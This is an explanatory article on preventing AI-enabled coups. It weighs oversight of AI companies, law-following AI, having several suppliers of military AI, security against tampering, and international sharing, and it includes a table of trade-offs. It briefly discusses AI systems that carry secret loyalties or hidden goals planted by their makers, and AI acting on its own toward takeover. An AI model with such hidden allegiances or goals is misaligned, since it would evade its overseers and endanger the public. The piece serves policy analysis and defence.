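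In his interview on The Cognitive Revolution, Davidson suggested two ways to reduce this danger. Several parts of government could have some insight into AI companies, without the head of state seeing everything. Governments could also set limits on AI without being able to direct it. A rule that no AI may help anyone stage a coup doesn't give officials a new means of seizing power, but the authority to tell a company's AI what to do might.

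In practice, a government can use its power to limit AI companies to direct what they do. A government that can take a model off the market, as American officials did in June 2026, can demand changes before it allows the model back. Davidson answers that many officials would have to agree to improper restrictions, and that the companies would notice them and could make them public. This is a real safeguard if officials have to give their reasons openly, but a much weaker one if they can act in secret.

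### Measures that help against several routes

Forethought lists eight rules for the use of AI and matches each to the kind of coup it would make harder. It marks only two as useful against every kind: AI should follow the law, and many people should have access to AI that is good at strategy and general intellectual work. Buying military AI from several suppliers makes it harder for a company leader to plant a secret loyalty throughout the army, but it does little to restrain a president who commands every supplier's machines. Dividing command among many officers restrains the president but wouldn't stop machines that secretly obeyed their maker, so a country would need both rules. Forethought also warns that several suppliers could still share one weakness if they all used the same project's AI.

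Some of these measures also move risk elsewhere:

| Measure | Whom it mainly restrains | Risk it could increase |
|---|---|---|
| AI that follows the law | Company leaders, rulers and generals | Little, though a ruler might change the law |
| Wide access to AI for strategy | Anyone seeking sole use of it | Misuse by people who gain access |
| Several suppliers of military AI | Company leaders | Little, but it leaves a president in command |
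| Divided command of military AI | Presidents and generals | Little, but it leaves secret loyalties in place |
| Security against tampering with models | Company insiders and foreign spies | Slower spread of AI, so a wider lead |
| Government oversight of AI companies | Company leaders | A coup by officials |
| A single national AI project | Leaders of private companies | A coup by its director or the president |

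Hadshar expects stronger security to reduce the danger overall, even though it would slow the spread of AI capabilities. Stronger security would keep out foreign spies and disloyal staff, but it would do little about the insider route unless it also applied to senior executives.

Forethought considers it especially dangerous for only one actor to have a powerful capability, but giving some capabilities to everyone would help terrorists and hostile states. It therefore recommends different access rules for different uses. Several government bodies should oversee AI that designs weapons, without sharing it widely. People who protect important systems should get hacking tools before anyone else does, while others monitor their use. AI that gives strategic advice should normally be public. If that would be too dangerous, Forethought would still share it with company employees, auditors, all political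 parties and foreign governments.

Many of these measures would also reduce the risk of AI takeover. An audit can find hidden goals whether a chief executive planted them or they arose by accident, and monitoring large uses of computing power could expose both human plotters and AI acting on its own. Davidson told AXRP that the main conflict was over whether to merge AI development into one project. Someone worried mostly about AI takeover could support a merged project that someone worried about coups would oppose, but both could support the same audits.

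Other measures could limit how far a coup would reach. Hadshar suggests building datacentres in democracies outside the United States. Forethought suggests supporting AI development and chip production in several countries, or a formal agreement to share decisions. It cites the precedent of the Quebec Agreement, which put American, British and Canadian representatives on a joint committee that managed the development of nuclear weapons. If such steps halved the share of the world that a coup in the leading AI country could reach, the coup's score in the invented example would fall from 5 to 2.5, though the coup would be no less likely. These steps might also give more governments the means to dominate their own people or their neighbours, so the choice of partner countries would matter.
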